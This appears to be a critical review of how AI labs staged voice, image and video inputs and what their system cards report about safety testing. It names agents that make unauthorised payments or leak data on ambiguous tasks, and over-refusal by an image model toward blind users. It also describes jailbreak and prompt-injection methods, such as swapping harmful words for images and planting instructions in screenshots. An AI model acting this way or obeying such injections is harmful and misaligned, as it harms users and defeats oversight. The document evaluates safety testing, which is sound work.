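By July 2026 OpenAI was releasing voice much faster. A few outsiders tried GPT-Live early, including Willison, who had used it for a few weeks (Willison, 2026, *8th July 2026*). On 8 July OpenAI began rolling it out worldwide as the default voice model for paying and free users, without a public alpha first.

There is a reasonable case for skipping that stage. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice mode, it had little experience of how people would talk to a native audio model. Two years later, it based some of its tests on recordings that users had agreed to share. GPT-Live also replaced an input that people already had. But listening and speaking at the same time was new, and longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance began only once the model had a very large audience.

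OpenAI still released GPT-Live in stages, but it mostly staged the product's functions and the places people could use it, rather than the number of users. On 23 July the model reached the desktop app, where people could ask it to carry out tasks on their computers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*). Developers got access on 10 September (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Later that month OpenAI added plugins, which connect the voice model to other applications (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT*).

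OpenAI introduced one safeguard three weeks after GPT-Live's public launch. On 31 July, it began adding a hidden watermark to supported audio from GPT-Live so that people could check whether a recording came from its models.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page from late October 2026, describes another safeguard, which came with plugins. When an action needs approval, the user has to give it on the screen, not by voice. OpenAI gives no reason, but the rule should stop a voice on the television from approving a payment. The page doesn't mention whether OpenAI reassessed its cybersecurity safeguards before adding plugins, as it had promised to do before enabling more tools. That promise may not cover plugins if the stronger model behind GPT-Live is the one that uses them.

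The same page lists time limits for GPT-Live. A Plus subscriber gets three hours in any 24-hour period, someone paying $100 a month gets fifteen, and someone paying $200 has no fixed limit. The limits are more likely meant to control costs than to keep people from becoming too attached to a voice, because a limit meant to prevent attachment would also apply to the customers who pay most.

GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing. OpenAI said it hoped to add them "soon" but didn't explain why they weren't ready. More than three months later GPT-Live still had neither, and only the older Advanced mode offered them. That mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, according to Willison, and did worse than GPT-Live in most categories of OpenAI's own difficult spoken safety tests. Anyone who wants to share a camera therefore has to use a voice model with weaker safety results, so holding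 video back from GPT-Live also has a safety drawback.

### Why the delays are hard to interpret

OpenAI's documents describe a lot of safety work during these delays, but that work may not have caused them. If a server shortage delayed a launch, the safety team would still use the extra time. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" at GPT-4's launch even with text alone, and in 2024 it named both infrastructure and safety as reasons to hold back audio. The product calendar matters too. GPT-Live came out in the same week that OpenAI reportedly planned to release its GPT-5.6 models (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*).

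Comparing releases reveals more about why an input was held back than the length of the delay does. Be My AI described faces everywhere except Illinois, which suggests that the law there was the reason. Bing offered GPT-4's image input weeks before ChatGPT did, which rules out the explanation that the model as a whole was unfit for release. No similar comparison exists for GPT-4o's live video or for the missing video in GPT-Live. OpenAI could settle such questions by stating publicly, before a delay begins, which test result or engineering milestone it is waiting for.

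Launch histories also leave out inputs that developers never released. If a developer tested a feature, disliked the results and dropped it, there may be no announcement or system card. That could make developers look less cautious than they are. But developers wrote most of the documents behind these histories, and they had an incentive to present delays as caution.

| Input | Wait for general access | Who could use it meanwhile | Reason OpenAI gave | Main changes before access widened |
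|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in GPT-4 | About six months after the text launch, to September 2023 | Be My Eyes testers, over a thousand alpha testers, and Bing users from July | Preparing the input for wider use and refining safeguards | Refusals about people in images; a filter for text inside pictures |
| Voice in GPT-4o | About four months after the demonstration, to September 2024 | Red teamers, then a limited alpha | Infrastructure, usability and safety | Check on the model's output voice; refusals to identify speakers |
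| Live video in GPT-4o | Nearly seven months after the demonstration, to December 2024 | Red teamers, with trusted partners also planned | Infrastructure, usability and safety | No video-specific changes in the August system card's list of safeguards |
| Voice in GPT-Live | None for ChatGPT users in July 2026; two months for developers | Red teamers and a few preview users before launch | None for the developers' wait | Safety training for voice; safeguards that can interrupt speech |
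| Video in GPT-Live | Still unavailable in late October 2026 | Subscribers could use video in the older Advanced mode | None; OpenAI said only that it was working on it | Not yet released |

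## What system cards report about image input

System cards are the main public evidence of how well models behave with image input. OpenAI published one for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on the day it began releasing image input in ChatGPT in September 2023. That whole card was about images. By May 2026, OpenAI covered the subject in a single four-row table.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4V

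To test whether images let users get around GPT-4's refusals, OpenAI took existing written requests that the model was supposed to refuse and converted them to a form that used images.

OpenAI adapted its GPT-4 tests on subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and violence by replacing up to two words in each request with images of the same meaning. For example, a picture of a knife replaced "kill". If a model refuses the typed request but answers the version with images, it has learned to react to certain words more than to what the user wants.

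OpenAI calls these pictures "image synonyms", and it used them in training too. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful short phrases in each written request for help with illicit behaviour, OpenAI replaced them with images from the web, and human reviewers threw out poor substitutions. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. That is good evidence that the training worked on the kind of disguise it was designed for. It is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody at OpenAI had thought of, because OpenAI doesn't say how much the test requests differed from the training examples.

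OpenAI also tested GPT-4V with a large set of text jailbreaks converted into images. Users had found many such jailbreaks by 2023, and they often work by leading a model through a convoluted chain of reasoning until it ignores its instructions. Software that searches typed prompts for known jailbreaks can't find them in images, so defending against them depends largely on how the model handles the text it reads there. OpenAI reports significant progress between an early version of GPT-4V and the one it launched.

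OpenAI also made screenshots of ordinary disallowed requests, with no jailbreak attached. The model and the refusal system around it together refused 100% of them, which OpenAI says was its internal target. Developers rarely publish a target like this (OpenAI gave none for emotional reliance in GPT-Live). But a company can reach 100% on a fixed set of screenshots by adjusting its safeguards until they block everything in the set, so the result doesn't show how often the system would refuse disallowed requests in other screenshots.

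### The filter for text inside pictures

OpenAI used both the model and a filter to catch written requests in images. The filter uses optical character recognition to extract any words from an upload, and OpenAI's moderation software then scores those words for harmful content.

The filter works only on words, so it finds nothing in a picture of a knife. It also can't recognise a request whose image and text are harmless separately but harmful together, and OpenAI named this as one of the new risks of combining text with images. For example, a user could upload a photograph of a neighbour in religious dress and type "Write a funny poem about why people like this shouldn't live here." The picture contains no text and the typed words don't mention a religion, so only a system that considers both together can tell whom the poem would attack. For requests like this, OpenAI had to depend on the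 model's training.

### Questions about people

GPT-4V refused to identify people in photographs more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI says it reduced the model's accuracy at naming them to 0%. The test photographs showed celebrities, politicians and, to represent private individuals, employees. Using employees avoids testing on strangers' faces, but a model is unlikely to have learned many employees' names, so the refusal rate is more informative than the accuracy figure for this group.

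The model also refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI's examples include asking of a photograph "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" OpenAI used examples from its red teaming to train the model to give short refusals. After the training, only half of the model's refusals of these questions were short enough to count as correct in style, up from 7.5% before. For illicit advice, the share rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

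OpenAI called this approach conservative, and the card has no matching figure for harmless questions, such as whether a man in a family photograph is smiling. The dispute with blind testers over faces that same month suggests that refusing too much caused real problems.

OpenAI also tested the model's abilities before adding refusals, using questions with five possible answers. The model judged race, gender and age with similar accuracy across groups. OpenAI still added refusals for most such questions, on the reasonable view that a system equally accurate across groups can do unequal harm depending on who uses it and for what. It also tested whether the model could solve CAPTCHAs and recognize places, and found that the model generally couldn't narrow a picture's location further than the city.

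### What the red teamers found

Outside experts looked for problems that prepared tests would miss. Medically trained red teamers found that GPT-4V could interpret a scan correctly once and wrongly another time, even when asked the same question. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the left side of the body, and confusing the two can direct treatment to the wrong side. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical function.

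GPT-4V misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their molecules. When two labels sat close together in a scientific diagram, it sometimes merged them into a term that doesn't exist. It also gave instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid, though they contained errors. Such errors limit how much the model can help a criminal, but they could harm someone who relies on it to tell whether a mushroom is poisonous. It identified some toxic mushrooms correctly, which might encourage people to trust its other identifications.

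The model also knew the history of the Templar cross but not that hate groups in the United States have adopted it. It usually refused requests that named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when the user supplied a picture without a name. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that others remained.

Red teamers also found failures unrelated to forbidden content. When they showed the model two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured the state whose flag came first.

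These findings don't include rates, so they can't show how often a user would run into a problem. They are useful because they show what kinds of failure occur, including some that a test counting only policy violations would miss. Such a test would score a confident misreading of a chest X-ray as safe, because the misreading breaks no content policy.

### From a full card to a table

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, covers a fast model that ChatGPT used until August. OpenAI tested image input by combining disallowed text with pictures in four categories, and reported not-unsafe scores between 0.969 and 0.990. These tests date from the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser for its user.

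The GPT-5.5 Instant system card reports no tests of whether the model identifies people in images, makes ungrounded inferences from them, solves CAPTCHAs, works out locations or follows text jailbreaks turned into screenshots. Its bias test varies the user's typed name and doesn't involve photographs. Its health tests grade written chat answers, and OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention medical scans. OpenAI may still run some of the 2023 GPT-4V tests privately, but the card doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 Instant is better or worse than GPT-4V at refusing to name a stranger in a photo.

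Even the newer image tests seem to have lost categories. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists six for OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. Two of them, illicit content and attack planning, are missing from the May table. GPT-5 Thinking scored 98.8% and 100% on these, and scores that high are a plausible reason to stop reporting a test, because it can no longer distinguish between models. But the May table now has no figure to compare with the 97.2% for illicit advice in 2023, perhaps the most important figure in the GPT-4V card.

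The remaining scores are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, covers the same four categories and some of the same older models.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant in the May card | GPT-5.5 Instant in the May card | GPT-5.3 Instant in the August card | GPT-5.5 Instant in the August card | GPT-5.6 Sol in the August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
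| Hate | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Extremism | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.923 |
| Erotic content | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

In the May card, about 2% of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to the self-harm image test broke OpenAI's policy, compared with about 13% in the August card. GPT-5.3 Instant's rate rose by a similar amount, so OpenAI very likely changed the test or the way it grades answers. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase, but it warns in the August card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change. The increase between cards is larger than any difference between models within either card.

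Comparisons within one card are safer, though they can still be hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than each of the three earlier Instant models in all four categories of the May table. OpenAI describes its performance as on par with GPT-5.3 Instant and says the small declines have low statistical significance. That may be true of each row taken alone, but if performance hadn't changed and the rows were independent, the chance of all four scores falling from GPT-5.3 would be about one in 16. This is weak evidence of a small decline, and it would be easier to judge if OpenAI published the number of test items behind each score.

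GPT-5.5 Instant's scores in the May card also don't establish that it handles images more safely than text. It scored 0.979 on hateful content with images and 0.827 on hateful content in text. OpenAI had already replaced its older text tests, which recent models passed almost every time, with tests built from real conversations that its models had handled badly. It doesn't say it did the same for the image tests, so the image score may be higher because the test was easier.

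The image section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is again one table. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, improved significantly on erotic content and were otherwise close to their predecessors.

Newer models don't always resist misuse better, however. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November release, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had weakened.

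### The virology test

In a footnote to the GPT-4V card, OpenAI said it had not focused on severe dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or self-replication because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". It relied on its assessment of GPT-4 instead. OpenAI seems to have reversed this position, as its 2026 cards use a test called Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology to help judge whether a model is dangerous in biology.

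The questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each describes a laboratory problem in detail and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer gets credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones, so even specialists score low. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

In the May card, OpenAI describes a set of 350 questions and reports that every model listed beat the "median domain expert baseline" of 22.1%. In the September card, which has 322 questions, OpenAI describes 22.1% as the mean score of 36 virology experts and uses a higher bar of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if its refusals are counted as correct, as OpenAI does to avoid underestimating what the model knows. SecureBio excluded the questions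 the model refused and measured 57.8% on what appears to be the same test.

Astra is clearly far better than most virologists at these questions, but it is much less clear that its ability to see images contributes to this. Despite the test's name, OpenAI says in the September card that the scenarios are only "sometimes accompanied by an image". It doesn't say how many have one, or give separate scores for questions with and without images. If half of them do, Astra's score (about 180 correct answers) could include anywhere from 19 to all 161 of the questions without images.

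Pictures are probably not the main reason for Astra's high virology score, because it can outperform most experts at some laboratory troubleshooting from text alone. TroubleshootingBench, another test in the same card, has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that experts wrote down from their own work, and OpenAI's description mentions no images. Astra scored 48.44%, against 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. However, it fell short of the expert bar on a similar test based on published protocols (41.36% against 54%).

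A better experiment would test the model on the illustrated questions in three forms: with the picture, with a virologist's written description of it, and with neither. If the model did much worse with neither, the questions would depend on the visual information. If it did as well with the description as with the picture, image input would add little for a user who could write such a description. But a novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which features to describe, and could send a photograph instead. Image input might therefore be most useful to people with the least training, the group that OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns.

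OpenAI's 2023 footnote was about the difference that images make, whereas the virology test measures everything a model can do, so OpenAI hasn't really reversed itself. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove the footnote wrong. The footnote is out of date as a guide to current models, though, because it describes a model that couldn't reliably recognise cocaine from a diagram. OpenAI may have noticed that the test's name is misleading. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from late October, lists a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". If this is the same test, the new name refers to the format of the answers and no longer mentions images.

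### Agents that read screens

An agent that works from screenshots may meet a prompt injection on any web page. OpenAI used to test how well its models resist prompt injections by placing malicious instructions in the data they received from connected services, such as a user's online files. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 56.1% of these attacks, and GPT-5.5 Instant resisted 99.2%. In August, OpenAI reported a perfect score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it dropped the test because recent models had saturated it.

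GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on a harder test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 collections and meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. According to OpenAI, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool used different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Gray Swan may not have tested the one with the perfect score. Even so, the contrast shows that a perfect score on a saturated test is weak evidence that a model can resist harder attacks.

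The number of attempts matters when comparing these results with OpenAI's own. In an automated internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a failure rate of 0.21%, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's 8.5% is nearly three times as high, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference. The results probably also differ because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red tests to measure the result. An outside company's attacks are a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar ones, but they don't show what would happen if attackers studied Astra and adapted.

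Neither figure is specific to screens. Gray Swan's rate pools computer use with coding and the use of software tools, where an agent may never receive an image. An agent could be good at ignoring instructions in a text file and bad at ignoring them in a screenshot, and the combined rate would not show the difference. To show how much risk image input adds, OpenAI would have to publish the rate for computer use separately, ideally testing the same instruction both as text and in an image.

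Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks in email, messaging and sales applications, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. OpenAI then gave the models a policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user, as it does by default for customers. Asking helps only when the agent realises that it is about to do something the user might not want. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

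### Why a refusal rate is not a rate of harm

All of these percentages depend on which requests the testers chose. For example, a model might wrongly answer 0.1% of crude harmful requests but 30% of clever ones. Its not-unsafe score would be about 0.97 on a test set of 90% crude requests and 10% clever ones, but about 0.73 if those proportions were reversed. Neither score measures how many crude and clever requests real users send.

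In an extreme example from the text tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, so a low score is expected from an older model. OpenAI also ran the test without the additional safeguards that protect its products. The 5.8% figure therefore does not mean that 94% of dangerous biology requests to GPT-5.6 Sol had been succeeding.

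A high score does not prove that harm is rare. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.969 on extremist content with images, which means that 31 in every 1,000 of its test answers broke the rules. To estimate the number of harmful answers per week, OpenAI would need to know how many people upload such material, how closely their requests resemble the test and how often its other safeguards take effect. To estimate the harm those answers caused, it would also need to know what people did with them. An extremist poem counts the same in the score whether the user deletes it or posts it to thousands of followers.

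In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated long conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. But OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulation may concentrate on situations that seldom arise, or the trial may have been too small to catch rare failures. OpenAI does not compare the image scores in that system card with real use, so it is unknown whether the same gap exists for images.

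## What system cards report about voice and video input

OpenAI's published tests of image input shrank over three years, but its voice tests became more realistic. For the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, the company mostly tested voice input by having software read its existing text tests aloud. For the GPT-Live card of July 2026, it also used recordings of its own users. The newer tests revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's older voice mode that had barely shown up in the converted text tests.

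### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

GPT-4o is an omni model that answers speech in about a third of a second on average. OpenAI had more than 100 outside red teamers test it in four phases. Together, they spoke 45 languages.

| Phase | Testers | Inputs | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Speech and text | Single exchanges with an early version |
| 2 | 30 | Speech, images and text | Single exchanges and longer conversations, with early safeguards |
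| 3 | 65 | Speech, images and text | Longer conversations, with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Speech and video | Live conversations with near-final versions in the iPhone app |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. The last group was in the best position to find problems that depend on timing, such as what happens when a user talks over the model.

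To measure how often GPT-4o failed, OpenAI had its Voice Engine software read aloud tests it had already written for text models, then scored the words of GPT-4o's answers. The not-unsafe score was 0.95 for typed requests and 0.93 for spoken ones. The score for avoiding unnecessary refusals was also about the same (0.81 for text and 0.82 for speech), so the model did not achieve its safety score on speech by refusing more harmless requests. This is good evidence that the refusals GPT-4o learned from text carried over to speech.

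OpenAI ran its 22 tests of medical knowledge in text alone, and said more work was needed to find out whether the results would hold for audio. It also used text for most of its tests of dangerous capabilities, though it did study spoken persuasion.

One of GPT-4o's safeguards also depends on text. The model can answer speech without a transcript, but OpenAI transcribes both sides of the conversation and runs moderation software on the text. If the user asks for erotic or violent speech, the software blocks the answer. It can't detect anything the transcript leaves out, such as a threatening tone.

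### Noise, accents and interruptions

OpenAI acknowledged that tests converted to synthetic speech might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and several people talking at once. To check accents, it tested GPT-4o with 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly, but not significantly, worse with these samples than with OpenAI's three preset voices. Its refusals didn't vary with the voice. Because the samples were all in English, the check didn't cover regional accents in other languages, such as Hindi or Spanish.

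Noise was a bigger problem. OpenAI saw the model's safety behaviour weaken when the recording was poor, when it contained background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model. It called the evidence anecdotal and gave no rates. People use voice assistants in kitchens, in cars and on buses, and they often interrupt. The score of 0.93 was measured with one clear voice and no background noise, which may be better than the conditions most users have.

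### Recognising and copying voices

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for some risks that text doesn't pose, such as identifying a speaker from their voice. An early version correctly refused to do this in 83% of test cases, and the released version did so in 98%. The model is still allowed to name a speaker if the recording itself gives the name. It is also allowed to name the author of a famous quotation, so if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should answer Abraham Lincoln. The released model handled these permitted requests correctly 83% of the time, up from 70% for the early version. Because OpenAI published both sets of figures, readers can see that the model didn't improve its refusals by refusing everything.

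The results for ungrounded inferences are harder to interpret because OpenAI combined two kinds of question into one accuracy figure, which rose from 60% to 84%. GPT-4o should refuse to judge how intelligent a speaker is, but it may say that someone sounds British if it hedges. The remaining errors could be guesses about intelligence, which might do harm, or needless refusals to discuss accents, which would mostly be annoying.

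GPT-4o has a filter that ends a conversation when the model imitates the user's voice. In internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice. Of the English conversations it flagged, 96% contained such a deviation, as did 95% of those in other languages.

That second figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, where imitation is rare. Suppose it happens in one conversation in 10,000, and the filter wrongly flags one normal conversation in 1,000. In 10,000 conversations, the filter would catch the one real case and cut off about ten normal ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Preventing voice cloning may justify that disruption to users. OpenAI said the filter was already disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

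### How GPT-Live compares with the older voice mode

OpenAI built two new sets of tests for GPT-Live. One uses recordings that people had agreed to share, processed to remove personal information. The other uses requests that OpenAI generated from its safety policies, aimed at difficult cases and converted into speech. OpenAI ran both sets on GPT-Live and on the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. The table shows the share of safe answers.

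| Category | Advanced mode, real recordings | GPT-Live-1, real recordings | Advanced mode, synthetic speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
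| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 is clearly better at handling requests for help with illicit behaviour, since it improved a great deal on both the synthetic speech and the real recordings. Whether it improved in the other categories depends on which set one trusts. Across the six categories that the sets share, it gained an average of 22 points on synthetic speech but only 4 on real recordings, and almost all of that 4-point gain came from illicit behaviour.

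OpenAI offers a plausible explanation. The synthetic requests are clear and deliberately constructed, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep trying to steer the model. For example, a synthetic test of emotional reliance might have someone say that the assistant is the only friend they need, while a real user might mention, twenty minutes into a chat, that she has cancelled dinner with her sister again. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use, but also says that failures on the real recordings can be subtler and less severe.

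Emotional reliance is the only category in which GPT-Live-1 did better than the older model on one set and worse on the other. On synthetic speech the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91, but on real recordings it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, so unsafe answers rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI says the fall is not statistically significant. By a standard calculation that treats the two models' answers as independent, a fall of this size would be significant with roughly 270 or more recordings, so the set for this category is probably smaller than that and could easily miss a real decline.

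GPT-Live-1 scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on emotional reliance even though the test favoured it, which is another reason to take the fall seriously. OpenAI built the real-recording set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled well. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of all requests, independently of each other. If a tester gives both models only the requests that the first one got wrong, the first scores zero and the second about 95%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's set is much less extreme than this, as the older model scored 0.96 in two categories, but it still gave GPT-Live-1 an advantage.

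GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, scored lower than GPT-Live-1 in all six categories of real recordings, including 0.84 for mental health and 0.78 for emotional reliance. The older mini model also scored 0.78 for emotional reliance, so free users saw no measured improvement in that category.

### Whether GPT-Live heard the recordings

It is unclear whether GPT-Live heard the real recordings. After describing how it removes personal information, OpenAI says only that it transcribed the audio, had the model produce an answer and then judged whether the answer was safe. The model may have received the transcript, or it may have heard the original audio while OpenAI used the transcript for its own records or for grading.

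Both readings are reasonable. OpenAI calls the tests "voice-native" and says they use real audio, which suggests the model heard it. But a person's voice can identify them, so replacing it with text would be a natural way to protect their privacy. OpenAI also explicitly says it used the synthetic speech as audio input, but doesn't say this about the recordings.

The difference matters most for mental health and self-harm. If a caller says "I'm fine" while crying, the transcript contains only "I'm fine." A model reading it couldn't notice the crying, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-Live responds well to distress in a voice. The results would describe how the model handles the words people use when they talk, which is useful but much closer to a text test.

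Even a test with the original audio could not easily measure GPT-Live's main new ability, listening while it talks, because the people in the recordings were reacting to the older Advanced Voice Mode. If GPT-Live would have stayed silent when Advanced Voice Mode spoke, the rest of the recording no longer fits the conversation. Testing interruptions properly requires live testers or a simulated caller who can respond.

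### Why the 2024 and 2026 scores can't be subtracted

GPT-4o scored 0.93 on spoken tests in 2024, and Advanced Voice Mode, which grew out of it, scored 0.63 for illicit behaviour on synthetic speech in 2026. These scores do not show that unsafe answers rose from 7% to 37%. The 2024 figure comes from existing text tests across many subjects, while OpenAI aimed the 2026 requests at the areas where it thought its models were weakest. OpenAI had also updated Advanced Voice Mode in the meantime and tested the latest version.

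The standard for a good answer may also have changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. The 2024 card had no score for emotional reliance. In it, OpenAI reported only that some early testers talked as if they had formed a bond with the model, saying things like "This is our last day together", and that it intended to study the matter further.

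The 2024 set and the synthetic set of 2026 both used computer-generated speech, so more realistic sound can't explain the lower scores. Most of the difference probably comes from what the requests asked for. A text test converted to speech keeps the words fixed, and it works well for checking whether a model still refuses a request that is spoken instead of typed. But it also keeps every gap in the original. If the text test has few hard questions about mental health, the spoken version will too, and a model can score 0.93 while handling such questions badly.

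### What the GPT-Live card leaves out

The newer card has better tests of ordinary conversation but omits several figures that OpenAI published in 2024. It gives no score for unnecessary refusals, so the perfect result on hate could come from good judgment or from refusing to discuss the subject. It also gives no score for identifying speakers or guessing their traits, although red teamers tested for both.

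OpenAI doesn't give the number of testers this time, or the rate of any failure they found. The testers did try distorted audio, which OpenAI had admitted in 2024 was a weakness. OpenAI says that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it gives no score for noisy or interrupted speech, so readers can't tell how much better GPT-Live handles either.

The card also has no accuracy figures for the safeguards that act during a call. These safeguards may let something harmful through, or they may end a call with someone who is describing suicidal thoughts and needs to keep talking. OpenAI published figures for both kinds of error for the GPT-4o voice filter.

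OpenAI publishes less about the voice models it sells to developers. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 with scores for reasoning and following instructions but none for safety. According to OpenAI, automated classifiers can halt some conversations, and developers can add their own safeguards. When GPT-Live-1 reached developers in September, OpenAI added custom voices and let the model delegate to whatever models and tools developers pair it with. The July scores describe GPT-Live as ChatGPT users get it, so they may not apply if a company gives it a different voice and a different model to consult.

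### Google's audio cards

Google publishes more cards for audio models than OpenAI does, but with fewer safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a model that holds live spoken conversations and accepts video. Google lists the content its policies aim to prevent, such as hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice, and describes the kinds of evaluation it carried out, but gives no safety scores. The list, which Google doesn't present as complete, doesn't include identifying speakers or emotional reliance.

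The capability results are much more detailed. On a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the model scored 95.9% when set to think at length and 70.5% when set to think as little as possible. A live assistant has to reply quickly, so developers have good reason to choose the faster setting. The model's safety behaviour might get worse too when it thinks less, but Google reports nothing about that. Two outside companies, Artificial Analysis and Scale AI, ran two of the three capability tests, and an outside safety test would have been at least as useful.

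For catastrophic risks, Google DeepMind relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model that stayed below its critical thresholds. This is sensible for weapons, because a weaker model is unlikely to know more about making them. The argument doesn't extend to risks that come from the voice itself, because a model that is worse at chemistry can still be more pleasant to talk to.

Google's translation models raise different problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (June 2026) says the company judged the first of these models on translation quality, delay and how natural it sounds. The translated voice can change gender, or get stuck on one speaker when several people talk quickly. In a hospital, a doctor might then hear a husband's answer in what sounds like the patient's voice. Google also warns that non-native accents can make the model's language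 detection less reliable, which is a serious limitation because the product's users often speak a second language.

The June card doesn't mention red teaming. The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which added two transcription models, mentions it but includes no findings or safety scores. Both cards refer readers to the November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro for risks and safeguards.

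When Google does publish safety results, it gives changes from an earlier model, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a September card for a model that accepts text, images, audio and video, reports that policy violations fell by 0.4 percentage points for text, rose by 5.4 points across languages and did not change for images. The card has no row for audio or video. Google calls the rise across languages slight, and says reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. But readers can't judge the size of the rise without the starting level. An increase of 5.4 points would nearly quadruple violations if the rate started at 2%, but would be modest if it started at 40%.

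Google mentions one pass mark, for child safety. Its specialist testers confirmed that Gemini 3.8 Flash met "required launch thresholds", but Google doesn't publish the thresholds or say whether the testers used speech or video.

### No separate safety score for video

Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a separate safety score for video input in any of these cards. OpenAI's red teamers used live video in the last phase of testing GPT-4o, but the company published no rates from that work. GPT-Live launched without video. Google's cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.8 Flash list video as an input but give no safety result for it. Anthropic has no video results to report because Claude doesn't accept video.

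The card for Gemini Omni Flash, which can edit a video that a user uploads, has no safety scores either. Google DeepMind describes red teaming by people and by software, and says it looked for deliberate misuse and for failures during innocent use. The model can also change what a person in a video says, but Google has restricted this ability while it works out how to offer it safely. The restriction suggests that Google found a serious risk through testing or judgment, but it doesn't show how the model responds to harmful requests that arrive as video.

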